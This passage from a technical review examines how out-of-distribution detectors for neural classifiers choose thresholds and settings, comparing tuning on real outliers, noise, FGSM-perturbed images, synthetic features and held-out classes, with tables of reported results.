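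On one of the banking datasets, the outliers include questions about 27 banking intents that the classifier had not learned. The table shows accuracy on this dataset. A familiar message counts as correct if the system assigns the right intent, and an outlier counts as correct if the system flags it. The cosine score measures a message's similarity to the closest validation message, using the network's internal representation.

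| Score | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with separate threshold data | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.0% | 79.7% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| Energy | 80.5% | 81.5% | 82.0% | 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.6% | 71.6% | 83.4% | 94.2% |
| Cosine | 93.0% | 52.5% | 83.1% | 93.5% |

The thresholds for softmax and energy still worked on the test messages, but the thresholds for the two distance-based scores did not, even though those scores had the best AUROC. The test set has 2,000 familiar messages and 2,080 outliers, so a system that flagged everything would be 51% accurate. The cosine detector flagged nearly every message and was 52.5% accurate.

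This problem came from the familiar messages used for validation, not from the choice of outliers. The experimenters had already used those messages to tune the classifier, which fitted them slightly too well. The messages' distances were therefore unusually small, which made the threshold too strict for new messages. Plots for another dataset support this explanation, because the outliers have similar scores in validation and test but the familiar messages do not.

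The cosine score had a validation AUROC of 100% on all seven datasets. This may be because the calculation didn't leave out the message being scored, in which case each validation message would match itself perfectly.

Khosla and Gangadharaiah corrected the thresholds by reserving a third of the familiar validation messages for threshold selection alone. They kept the same tuning outliers. Accuracy with the cosine score rose to 83.1% on the banking dataset and more than doubled on two others. The study provides little evidence about transfer between kinds of outlier, because its validation and test outliers were similar, but it shows that a threshold can fail for another reason and that AUROC won't reveal the failure.

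### Choosing a network layer for skin-lesion images

Doctors sometimes mark a patient's skin with ink or place a colour chart beside a lesion before photographing it. A classifier trained on clean photographs may be unreliable on such images, so a detector should flag them. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on this task and on photographs of industrial parts, with 3,795 settings in total. They found that most detectors are better at detecting marks similar in colour to the lesion. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

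For the Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet, AUROC was 77% for red ink, which resembles the lesions, and 64% for green, purple and black ink. The detector's only setting in this study is which one of the ResNet's 66 candidate layers it uses. Anthony and colleagues found that AUROC varied considerably between layers, and that at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. They also cite earlier work in which the best layer for one kind of artefact was the worst for another.

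They chose the best setting separately for each kind of artefact, using the detector's scores on that artefact. Like ODIN's original results, the reported AUROC therefore assumes that the designer knows which kind of outlier will arrive. An invented example with two layers shows how much difference this can make:

| | Red ink | Black ink | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 80% | 55% | 67.5% |
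| Late layer | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Best layer for each ink | 80% | 70% | 75% |

Choosing the layer separately gives an average of 75%, but a detector with one fixed layer can reach only 67.5%. In general, if $A_k(j)$ is the AUROC of setting $k$ on outliers of kind $j$, and there are $J$ kinds, then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} A_k(j) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \max_k A_k(j)$$

The left side is the best average that any single setting can achieve, and the right side is the average when the best setting is chosen separately for each kind of outlier. They are equal only if one setting is best for every kind. Selecting the highest of many measurements can also favour one that was high by chance, but Anthony and colleagues averaged each result over 25 trained networks, so chance probably adds little.

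This kind of selection also favours detectors with many settings. On the ResNet, KNN had 330 possible combinations of layer and number of neighbours, Mahalanobis had 66 possible layers, and the softmax baseline had no settings to tune. Some of KNN's advantage over the baseline may therefore come from the selection.

The procedure is more defensible for the question Anthony and colleagues were asking, which was whether a mark's colour affects detection even when the detector has good settings for that colour. They also compared red ink with green at a single layer, the one that worked best on all the outliers together, and the difference was statistically significant. But a hospital couldn't tell from these results how well a detector tuned on red ink would detect black ink.

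### What makes settings transfer

The results of Shafaei and colleagues suggest that detectors with more settings should depend more on the tuning outliers. Mondal and colleagues compared three ways of tuning, and their results can be used to check this. For each detector, the table gives the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC that the three ways produce on each test set, averaged over the test sets, in percentage points. MobileNet is a small convolutional network.

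| Detector | Settings | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet | ImageNet, ResNet | ImageNet, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| ReAct | 1 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| ASH | 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| VRA | 3 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| PLF | 7 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 |

The number of settings a detector has is only a rough guide to how much it varies. On CIFAR-100, the detectors with several settings clearly vary more than those with one, but the other columns fit this pattern less well. On CIFAR-10, VRA varies more than PLF although it has fewer settings. On ImageNet with a ResNet, the detector that varies most is KNN, whose only setting is the number of neighbours. The search allowed any number from 1 to 500, and KNN's AUROC on iNaturalist was 64% after tuning on noise but 86% after tuning on perturbed images. The variation also depends on how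 strongly each setting affects the scores over the range searched.

Most of the variation comes from tuning on noise. Without it, the average difference falls from 15.5 points to 1.1 for VRA on CIFAR-10, from 13.3 to 0.9 for PLF on CIFAR-100, and from 11.3 to 0.3 for KNN on the ImageNet ResNet. Perturbed photographs and images from left-out classes are quite different as outliers, but both resemble the training data, and tuning on either gave settings that worked about equally well. A detector with seven settings can therefore perform consistently across some tuning sets and fail badly with another.

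Tuning on noise can work well, however. For ReAct on the ImageNet ResNet, it gave the best result of the three choices on four of the five test sets. With MobileNet, trained on the same images, it gave the worst result on all five. The noise and the test outliers were the same for both networks, so whether the settings transferred depended on the network.

Anthony and colleagues showed how this can happen by training some networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and others on copies in which they had darkened the heart. To create outliers, they added small squares of varying brightness to the X-rays. With the networks trained on the original X-rays, the Mahalanobis detector was better at finding bright squares, and its AUROC fell by about 6% from the brightest to the darkest. With the networks trained on darkened hearts, it was better at finding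 dark squares.

A detector may therefore treat similar-looking outliers very differently, or different-looking ones alike. To check whether the tuning outliers resemble later ones for the detector, a designer has to run both through the trained network, which is possible only after the later ones arrive.

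## Tuning on artificial outliers and held-out classes

A designer who has no outliers can make some, either from random numbers or from the training data. This is usually easy, and it works even where real outliers would be expensive or dangerous to collect. Artificial outliers only have to lead to roughly the same settings as the inputs that arrive later would, even if they look different from those inputs.

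### Noise images

Sun, Guo and Li chose ReAct's clipping level using images of random noise, with every pixel value drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. ReAct depends on outliers producing a few very large activations, and they found a similar pattern with noise. The 90th percentile, which they chose using the noise, was also the best of their candidates on the test photographs. They also used it for a MobileNet and for networks trained on CIFAR.

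Noise images have their own setting, the standard deviation of the pixel values. Mondal and colleagues draw the values around a mid-grey of 128 with a standard deviation of 32, 64 or 128, and clip them to the range 0 to 255. At 32, almost no values are clipped, and the image is a soft grey speckle. At 128, about a third of the values end up at 0 or 255. Mondal and colleagues report that the noise level makes a significant difference to detection, and they suspect that earlier researchers picked it by hand.

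### Perturbed training images

Noise images have nothing in common with the training data. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, instead starts from a training image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and changes it so as to confuse the network:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's training loss, so every pixel changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the correct answer less likely. The picture still shows the same object, but the network often misclassifies it. When Lee and colleagues attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 this way, its accuracy fell from 78% to 12%.

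Mondal and colleagues justify using such images as outliers by citing earlier work, which suggests that adversarial perturbations push an image into a region where the training data is sparse. Lee and colleagues had already tuned detectors this way in 2018, although Mondal and colleagues describe the approach as absent from the literature on out-of-distribution detection. Besides using real outliers, Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector and ODIN on familiar images and their FGSM versions. The table shows FPR95 for two of their outlier sets.

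| Network and training data | Outliers | Softmax baseline | ODIN, tuned on real outliers | ODIN, tuned on FGSM images | Mahalanobis, tuned on real outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.8% | 13.8% | 29.5% | 9.2% | 10.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 33.4% | 3.8% | 7.1% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 73.3% | 29.4% | 60.2% | 17.5% | 37.8% |
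| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 83.3% | 58.8% | 57.9% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 67.5% | 13.4% | 59.7% | 3.6% | 24.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 54.6% | 26.2% | 30.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.7% | 37.3% | 87.8% | 8.1% | 58.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 81.2% | 54.4% | 68.4% | 9.1% | 43.4% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the Mahalanobis detector keeps its performance without real outliers. Their results support this in 13 of the 18 combinations of network, training data and outliers, where tuning on FGSM images instead of real outliers raised the detector's FPR95 by less than five points. In the other five, which include all three outlier sets for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose by 20 to 50 points. The detector tuned on FGSM images still beat the softmax baseline in all 18.

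They also say that the Mahalanobis detector tuned on FGSM images outperforms ODIN tuned on real outliers. By FPR95, it does so in 15 of the 18 cases, and the three exceptions all have SVHN's house numbers as the outliers. An FGSM image is a photograph of a familiar object with a faint pattern added, whereas a house number has different content. The layers that respond to the pattern may not be the ones that respond to digits, so the detector may learn unsuitable layer weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because ODIN has no layer weights and also did much worse on SVHN.

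Tuning on FGSM images can also leave a detector no better than the softmax baseline. For a DenseNet trained on house numbers, ODIN tuned this way has the same FPR95 as the baseline, to the decimal, on all three outlier sets. Tuning probably selected a temperature of 1 and no perturbation, which makes ODIN identical to the baseline. Tuning on real outliers lowered FPR95 by two to four points.

### Averaged and shuffled photographs

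A designer who doesn't trust any one recipe can combine several. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021) did this in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, which concerns networks that can give one picture several labels, such as "dog" and "car". They tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on a mixture of five kinds of artificial outlier:

- Gaussian noise
- uniform noise, in which every pixel value in a range is equally likely
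- the arithmetic mean of two training images, pixel by pixel
- the geometric mean of two training images
- one training image cut into 16 equal patches and put back together in random order

If a pixel has the value 0.9 in one image and 0.1 in the other, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$, so the geometric mean gives a darker picture wherever the two images differ. Shuffling an image's patches keeps its colours and textures but destroys their arrangement.

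Averaged photographs are questionable outliers for this kind of network, because Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues count an input as an outlier only if it shows none of the known classes. The average of a dog picture and a car picture shows a faint dog and a faint car, so it is arguably in-distribution. Shuffled pictures have the same problem if an object is small enough to fit inside one patch.

Their results suggest that tuning on this set usually made ODIN equivalent to the largest logit. In a multi-label network, each class's probability, $e^{f_i}/(1+e^{f_i})$, depends only on that class's logit. Dividing all the logits by a temperature therefore doesn't change which image has the higher maximum, and without the perturbation ODIN ranks images exactly as the largest logit does. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues tested two kinds of network on three datasets, and in five of the six cases ODIN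 and the largest logit have identical FPR95 and AUROC. For a DenseNet trained on everyday scenes from MS-COCO, for example, FPR95 is 43.53% for both. In these five cases, the search evidently chose a perturbation of zero. This may have been the right choice, but they did not tune on real outliers for comparison. They were comparing ODIN with their own score, which adds up a quantity over all the labels and has no settings to tune.

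### Outliers made from a network's features

The next recipe doesn't produce pictures at all. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a detector called LogitGap, whose score is the average gap between the largest logit and the ones that follow it. With the logits sorted so that $z_1$ is the largest,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} (z_1 - z_j)$$

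If $N$ equals the number of classes, this is the same average gap that determines ODIN's ranking at very high temperatures. Liang, Hou and colleagues found that the smallest logits carry little information, because a picture of a dog gets low logits for hundreds of irrelevant classes whether or not "dog" is one of the known classes. They therefore use only the $N$ largest logits, and $N$ is the detector's only setting.

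They choose the $N$ that makes the average score of familiar images exceed that of outliers by as much as possible. The largest logit contributes the same amount to this difference whatever $N$ is, so only the others matter. Let $\bar z_N$ be the average of the second to the $N$-th largest logits. The rule is then to pick the $N$ for which $\bar z_N$ is higher for outliers than for familiar images by the widest margin. Suppose that in a network with four classes the sorted logits average 10, 5, 2 and 1 for familiar images and 8, 6, 5 and 1 for outliers:

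| $N$ | $\bar z_N$, familiar images | $\bar z_N$, outliers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The best choice is 3. The fourth logit is the same for both groups, so including it only dilutes the difference.

This rule needs outliers, and Liang, Hou and colleagues make them from 100 familiar images. They run the images through the network, take the features $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two images from different classes, and compute

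$$h' = \alpha h_i + (1-\alpha) h_j + \beta \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the result is 30% one image and 70% the other, plus noise. The last step of the network turns these invented features into logits.

They tested the recipe on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which can classify a picture by comparing it with class names. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the synthetic outliers gave an $N$ of 88. Real outliers gave 100 with NINCO, 110 with ImageNet-O and 90 with ImageNetOOD, a hand-checked collection of 637 unfamiliar classes. Using 88 instead raised FPR95 by at most 0.35 points, from 71.6% to just under 72% on ImageNet-O.

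That is a close match, but the choice of $N$ doesn't matter much within a wide range. On NINCO, FPR95 is about 77% with the 100 largest logits, 76% with about 400, and 80% with nearly all 1,000. The value chosen with real NINCO images doesn't give the lowest FPR95 on NINCO because the selection rule compares average scores rather than FPR95. Simply setting $N$ to a fifth of the number of classes gives an average FPR95 of 75.2% on the three outlier sets, and choosing $N$ with synthetic outliers lowers this only to 74.9%. The synthetic outliers help more on three sets of far outliers, where they lower the average from 43.4% to 41.1%. The one-fifth rule also depends on real outliers, since Liang, Hou and colleagues adopted it after seeing which values worked on their test sets.

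The recipe also has two settings of its own, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, while the detector it tunes has only one. Liang, Hou and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.8 for ImageNet and a 100-class subset, and to 0 for two subsets with 10 and 20 classes. They don't explain how they chose these values.

### Holding out classes

Mondal and colleagues get their outliers by making the network forget something. A photograph of a truck is in-distribution for a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. If they train another network of the same design without the trucks, the same photograph becomes an outlier for it, and a real photograph rather than an invented one. The procedure has six steps:

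1. Pick $M$ of the classes at random and train a new network on the rest.
2. Repeat this with other random choices of $M$ classes, to get $R$ networks.
3. For each network, draw $S$ tuning sets. Each contains familiar images from the classes that the network learned and outliers from the classes that it did not.
4. Find the detector settings with the lowest average loss over all the networks and tuning sets.
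5. Do all this for several values of $M$, and choose among them by drawing fresh tuning sets and computing the loss again.
6. Use the resulting settings on the original network, which has learned all the classes.

The average in step 4 extends the loss from the usual tuning problem to many networks:

$$\ell(\phi \mid M) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} L\big(d_\phi;\, f_i,\, D_{\text{in}}^{ij},\, D_{\text{out}}^{ij}\big)$$

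Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th retrained network, and $D_{\text{in}}^{ij}$ and $D_{\text{out}}^{ij}$ are the familiar images and outliers in its $j$-th tuning set. Averaging makes the choice of setting depend less on which classes are held out. Suppose one setting has an AUROC of 95% when trucks are held out and 60% when cats are, while another has 85% and 80%. A designer who held out only trucks would choose the first setting, but the second has the higher average over both networks, 82.5% compared with 77.5%.

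For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues let $M$ run from 1 to 5 and made ten random choices for each value, using ten random seeds. This gave 50 ways of splitting the classes and 50 networks to train. With $M = 2$, for instance, one network might learn eight classes and treat cats and trucks as outliers. They used the negative of AUROC as the loss and searched for the best settings with Bayesian optimisation. (The published formulas ask for the maximum of the loss, where the text says "minimize". The slip is harmless if one reads the loss as AUROC.)

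$M$ should be large enough for the held-out classes to reflect how varied outliers can be, but small enough that the retrained networks stay similar to the one the detector will monitor. The last step assumes that settings carry over from the retrained networks to the original. For VRA and PLF, Mondal and colleagues make this assumption more plausible by searching over percentiles instead of fixed levels. VRA's lower level, for example, is set at a percentile of the activations between the 10th and the 80th, so it rises if the original network has larger activations than the retrained ones.

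As written, the algorithm draws the familiar images for tuning from the same data that trained the network. Networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, so the tuning outliers could look easier to detect than they are. The paper also mentions separate tuning data, so the experiments may have avoided this problem.

### Results with held-out classes

Mondal and colleagues compared three kinds of tuning. The table gives the AUROC for two ResNets after each kind, averaged over six test sets for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet.

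| Detector | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, FGSM images | CIFAR-10, held-out classes | ImageNet, noise | ImageNet, FGSM images | ImageNet, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRA | 74.5% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 85.2% |
| PLF | 86.0% | 87.6% | 89.3% | 84.5% | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| ReAct | 89.3% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 87.2% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| ASH | 77.9% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
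| KNN | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 71.4% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Tuning on held-out classes works best for VRA and PLF, the detectors with three and seven settings. This also holds for the other three networks that Mondal and colleagues tested, so held-out classes give these two detectors their highest average in all ten cases. The largest improvement is for PLF on a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, where AUROC is 87% with held-out classes, 82% with noise and 80% with FGSM images.

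Elsewhere, much of the advantage of tuning on held-out classes is over tuning on noise. When VRA has to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, its AUROC is 71.8% after tuning on noise, 85.7% after tuning on FGSM images (perturbed photographs) and 86.2% after tuning on held-out classes. Replacing noise with FGSM images gains about 14 points. Using held-out classes instead, which involves 50 retrained networks, adds another half a point, less than the standard deviation of either result.

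The results are mixed for the detectors with one setting. Tuning on FGSM images gives ASH its best average on four of the five networks, while tuning on held-out classes does so on none. For KNN on the ImageNet ResNet, FGSM images work as well as held-out classes and require no retraining.

With the ImageNet ResNet, Mondal and colleagues' table shows that their method is best for PLF on three of the five test sets, not all five as they write. Noise is slightly better on OpenImage-O (91.1% against 91.0%) and much better on Textures (95.4% against 90.3%). Their claim is correct for the network trained on 200 classes.

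No way of tuning made ASH work on CIFAR-10. Even when tuned on held-out classes, it scores about ten points below the result that Kim and colleagues report for plain energy, which needs no tuning. Mondal and colleagues use the variant ASH-B, which gives all the surviving activations the same value. This erases the differences between them even if none are removed, so no setting in the search turns ASH off.

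### Held-out classes against real outliers

The comparisons so far are among substitutes for real outliers. Mondal and colleagues also compared held-out classes with the photographs in the OpenOOD benchmark's tuning sets. Each cell below shows the AUROC with the benchmark's tuning set, then the AUROC with held-out classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near outliers | CIFAR-10, far outliers | ImageNet, near outliers | ImageNet, far outliers |
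|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRA | 88.9 → 87.4 | 92.1 → 91.6 | 77.8 → 75.3 | 94.9 → 91.9 |
| PLF | 89.7 → 86.8 | 92.7 → 90.6 | 76.8 → 78.1 | 95.3 → 91.9 |
| ReAct | 87.1 → 87.5 | 90.4 → 91.0 | 77.4 → 77.4 | 93.7 → 92.6 |
| ASH | 75.3 → 78.0 | 78.5 → 80.7 | 78.2 → 78.2 | 95.7 → 95.3 |
| KNN | 90.6 → 90.5 | 93.0 → 92.8 | 71.1 → 71.5 | 90.2 → 89.9 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that their method can replace real outliers "without an appreciable performance loss". This is fair for near outliers. Counting CIFAR-100 and the 200-class version of ImageNet as well, tuning on held-out classes does better than tuning on real outliers in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the average difference is a tenth of a point. For far outliers, it does better in 4 of 20 comparisons and worse in all ten on the two ImageNet datasets, where the average loss is 1.7 points.

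The losses are largest for the detectors the method is supposed to help most. PLF's AUROC on far outliers for ImageNet falls from 95.3% to 91.9%. For VRA and PLF, held-out classes are the best of the three substitutes, but a collection of real photographs is often better.

The benchmark's tuning set for ImageNet has an advantage in this test because the far outliers include other images from the same collection. The two sides may also have used different search methods. OpenOOD's software tries a fixed list of values, while Bayesian optimisation can choose values between them, so part of each difference in results may come from the search method. This could help explain why ASH improves on CIFAR-10.

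### What the recipes assume

All of these methods rely on assumptions about the outliers that will arrive. A designer who tunes on noise assumes that a setting that rejects static will also reject photographs of unknown objects. LogitGap's synthetic outliers are based on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs have features between those of familiar classes. Liang, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that outliers derived from familiar data may not fully capture real ones, and rely on experiments to show that the derived ones are good enough for choosing $N$.

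*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes the same weakness in VOS, a method that uses artificial outliers to train a network. VOS draws these outliers from regions of the feature space where familiar data is unlikely, and assumes that a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, can describe them. If the network's features don't separate normal from abnormal inputs well, the artificial outliers may overlap with the familiar data. Mixing the features of two classes could have this effect too. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a mixture of two breeds may resemble a third. Tuning on many such mixtures would favour settings that reject real dogs.

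The recipes also have settings that need tuning. Instead of a collection of photographs, the designer has to choose a noise level, a perturbation size, a pair of mixing weights or a number of held-out classes. To their credit, Mondal and colleagues address this directly. They select the noise level (from three values) and the perturbation size (0.005, 0.01 or 0.1) in the same way as $M$, by tuning the detector for each value and keeping the value that gives the best result on fresh samples.

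This rule is flawed because it tests each perturbation value on outliers made with that same value. Suppose the best settings for a perturbation of 0.005 reach an AUROC of 80% on images with that perturbation, and the best settings for 0.1 reach 99% on images perturbed by 0.1. The rule picks 0.1. But images with stronger perturbations may be easier to detect, and the settings tuned on the harder images may work better on real outliers. Using fresh samples reduces the effect of luck in drawing the images, but it doesn't make the two tests comparable.

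The same applies to $M$, the number of held-out classes, and the published results let us check this. For the network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, Mondal and colleagues report test results with 10, 20, 30 and 40 classes held out. Their main comparison uses the results with 10 held-out classes for ASH, KNN and PLF. For all three detectors, no other value of $M$ gives a lower average AUROC on the test outliers. The difference was less than one point for each detector, because most detectors are not very sensitive to $M$. PLF is more sensitive on the full ImageNet, where its AUROC on Textures is 92.5% with 50 held-out classes and 87.6% with 200.

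Held-out classes also take much more computation than the other recipes. Generating noise takes seconds, and an FGSM image takes one gradient calculation. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 networks for CIFAR-10, and their settings imply 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each design of ImageNet network. They report that each experiment took about half an hour on a workstation, but don't specify what counts as one experiment. If it means training one CIFAR-10 network, the 50 networks take about a day. The designer can use the same networks to tune any number of detectors, but has to train new networks when the classes or the network design change. Mondal and colleagues warn that the method could require too much computation for large language models or for networks that label every pixel of an image. The method also requires the original training data. A post-hoc detector is attractive partly because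 it works on a model that somebody else trained, and a user who has only the finished model can't retrain it without some of its classes.

Held-out classes also resemble only near outliers, because they come from the same dataset as the familiar classes and share its sources and image quality. Mondal and colleagues expect a detector that can handle these hard cases to handle easier ones too. The results for ImageNet's far outliers are evidence against this, as is the earlier experiment in which tuning on 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes almost disabled ODIN.

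Tuning on noise has the opposite weakness. On the ImageNet ResNet, tuning PLF on noise instead of held-out classes raises its AUROC by 5 points on Textures, a far set, and lowers it by 9 on SSB-hard, a near one. VRA shows the same pattern. Tuning on both noise and held-out classes might give a better compromise, but Mondal and colleagues tested them only separately. A designer who combined them would also have to choose how much weight to give each, and the right choice depends on how many near and far outliers the system will receive.

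## Choosing settings from in-distribution data alone

Artificial outliers bring their own assumptions and settings, so some researchers want detectors that need no outliers. Macêdo and colleagues set the strictest requirements, ruling out outlier data and any search for settings, and requiring the network to classify as accurately and run as fast as an ordinary one. They knew of only two detectors that qualified, their own and the maximum softmax probability.

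As the impossibility theorems imply, such detectors still depend on an assumption about outliers, which in this case is part of their design.

### The energy score at its default temperature

The simplest way to avoid tuning is to use a score that has nothing to tune. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. In its general form it has a temperature:

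$$E_T(x) = T \log \sum_j \exp\!\big(f_j(x)/T\big)$$

They set $T$ to 1, which gives the version that ReAct and similar detectors use, and describe the result as "parameter-free".

Their case against the softmax score starts from an identity. At $T = 1$,

$$\log \max_i S_i(x) = \max_i f_i(x) - E_1(x)$$

The log of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar images, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between familiar images and outliers. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an outlier image of a house number have maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

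Liu and colleagues also argue that training raises the energy score where training data is dense, but the training loss alone doesn't determine which images get high energy scores. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits raises its energy score by that number without changing its softmax probabilities, and therefore without changing the loss. The evidence has to come from experiments. The table shows FPR95 for a Wide ResNet, averaged over six outlier sets.

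| Training data | Softmax baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 35.7% | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 74.6% | 54.0% | 73.6% |

Energy slightly outperforms ODIN on both datasets, but it is far behind the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100. It also doesn't beat the softmax baseline on every measure. For the CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC is lower than the baseline's on textures (85.2% against 88.5%) and house numbers (91.0% against 91.9%).

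Liu and colleagues chose the temperature partly by measuring FPR95 on outliers. They tried temperatures from 1 to 1000 and found that high temperatures made detection worse. When $T$ is very large, the energy score is roughly a constant plus the average of all the logits, so the largest logit counts no more than the others. The dog in the earlier example has logits of 10, 7 and 0, and the outlier has 8, 4 and 4. At $T = 1$ their energy scores are 10.0 and 8.0, but their average logits are 5.7 and 5.3, so most of the difference disappears at high temperatures.

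A temperature of 1 is a natural default for the energy score because the network was trained with it. But for ODIN the same default gives the plain softmax score, which ODIN was designed to improve on. Researchers know that the default suits the energy score and not ODIN because they tried both on outliers. Some still tune the energy score's temperature; *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, lists five candidates from 0.1 to 2.

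### Generalized ODIN

Hsu and colleagues let the network learn the temperature. Their detector, Generalized ODIN, starts from an explanation of why classifiers are confident about outliers. Let $d_{\text{in}}$ stand for the event that an input is in-distribution. A classifier that has seen only familiar inputs takes this event for granted, so the probability it computes for class $y$ is

$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}$$

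For an outlier, both probabilities on the right should be low. Suppose the probability of being in-distribution is 0.1, and the probability of being in-distribution and belonging to the most likely class is 0.09. The quotient is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, so the classifier looks confident, even though either probability alone would have been low enough to identify the outlier.

Training data can't teach a network these two probabilities separately, because every training example is in-distribution. Hsu and colleagues instead build a quotient into the network and rely on training to give its parts a useful meaning. The logit for class $i$ becomes

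$$f_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}$$

The network computes both parts from the activations of the penultimate layer. The divisor $g(x)$ is a single number between 0 and 1. The numerator $h_i(x)$ measures how well the activations match class $i$. Hsu and colleagues tried three measures and mostly report results for the cosine of the angle between the activations and a vector learned for each class. The score is the largest $h_i(x)$, without the divisor.

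The analogy with probabilities is loose, because the network still applies softmax to the quotient. Dividing every logit by $g(x)$ works like dividing by a temperature, but the network computes a separate temperature for each image. With cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the first class gets 98% of the probability if $g$ is 0.1 and 55% if $g$ is 0.5.

The network can lower its training loss by raising $h$ for the correct class or by lowering $g$. Raising $h$ is easy on a typical image, but $h$ may stay low on an unusual one, so reducing the loss there depends more on lowering $g$. A typical image might end up with $h = 0.9$ and $g = 0.09$, and an unusual one with $h = 0.4$ and $g = 0.04$. Both have a logit of 10, but $h$ distinguishes them. The method assumes that outliers will behave like unusual training images. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the structure encourages $h$ and $g$ to take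 on these roles but does not guarantee it.

Experiments by Hsu and colleagues suggest that $g$ often isn't the probability of being in-distribution. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the cosine version of $h$ has an AUROC of 92% to 94% on six sets of photographs, while $g$ gets 36% to 54%, which is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, $g$ reaches 85% to 93%. Hsu and colleagues take its success in many experiments as a sign that it is more than a temperature.

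The network does need $g$ during training. With $g$ fixed at 1, the AUROC of the cosine score on CIFAR-100 falls to between 60% and 65%. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with 100 classes and no divisor, softmax can't give any class more than 7% of the probability, and the network can't fit its training data properly. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) solves the same problem with a scale that the network learns. According to Macêdo and colleagues, that design can lower classification accuracy by a few percentage points, so its inventors suggest running two networks, one to classify and one to detect outliers.

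Generalized ODIN keeps ODIN's second step, which shifts the pixels by $\varepsilon$ to raise the score. To choose $\varepsilon$, Hsu and colleagues maximise the total score of the familiar validation images:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{in}}} s(\tilde{x}_\varepsilon)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_\varepsilon$ is the image after the shift. They try six values, from 0.0025 to 0.08. The total usually rises at first, then falls when the shift becomes too large for the gradient to predict its effect. The rule relies on the observation that the shift raises familiar images' scores more than those of outliers. These invented averages show how it could fail:

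| $\varepsilon$ | Familiar images | Outliers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.70 | −0.04 |

The rule picks 0.01, although 0.005 separates the groups better. Hsu and colleagues suggest halving the chosen value in case the coarse grid overshoots, which here would give 0.005. But a designer who has only the familiar images can't tell whether halving will help.

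In their results for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, adding the shift raises the cosine version's average AUROC on the six sets of photographs from 92.5% to 95.0%. For CIFAR-10, the average falls slightly, from 97.3% to 97.1%. The grid doesn't include zero, so the rule couldn't have turned the shift off.

### ODIN and Mahalanobis without outliers

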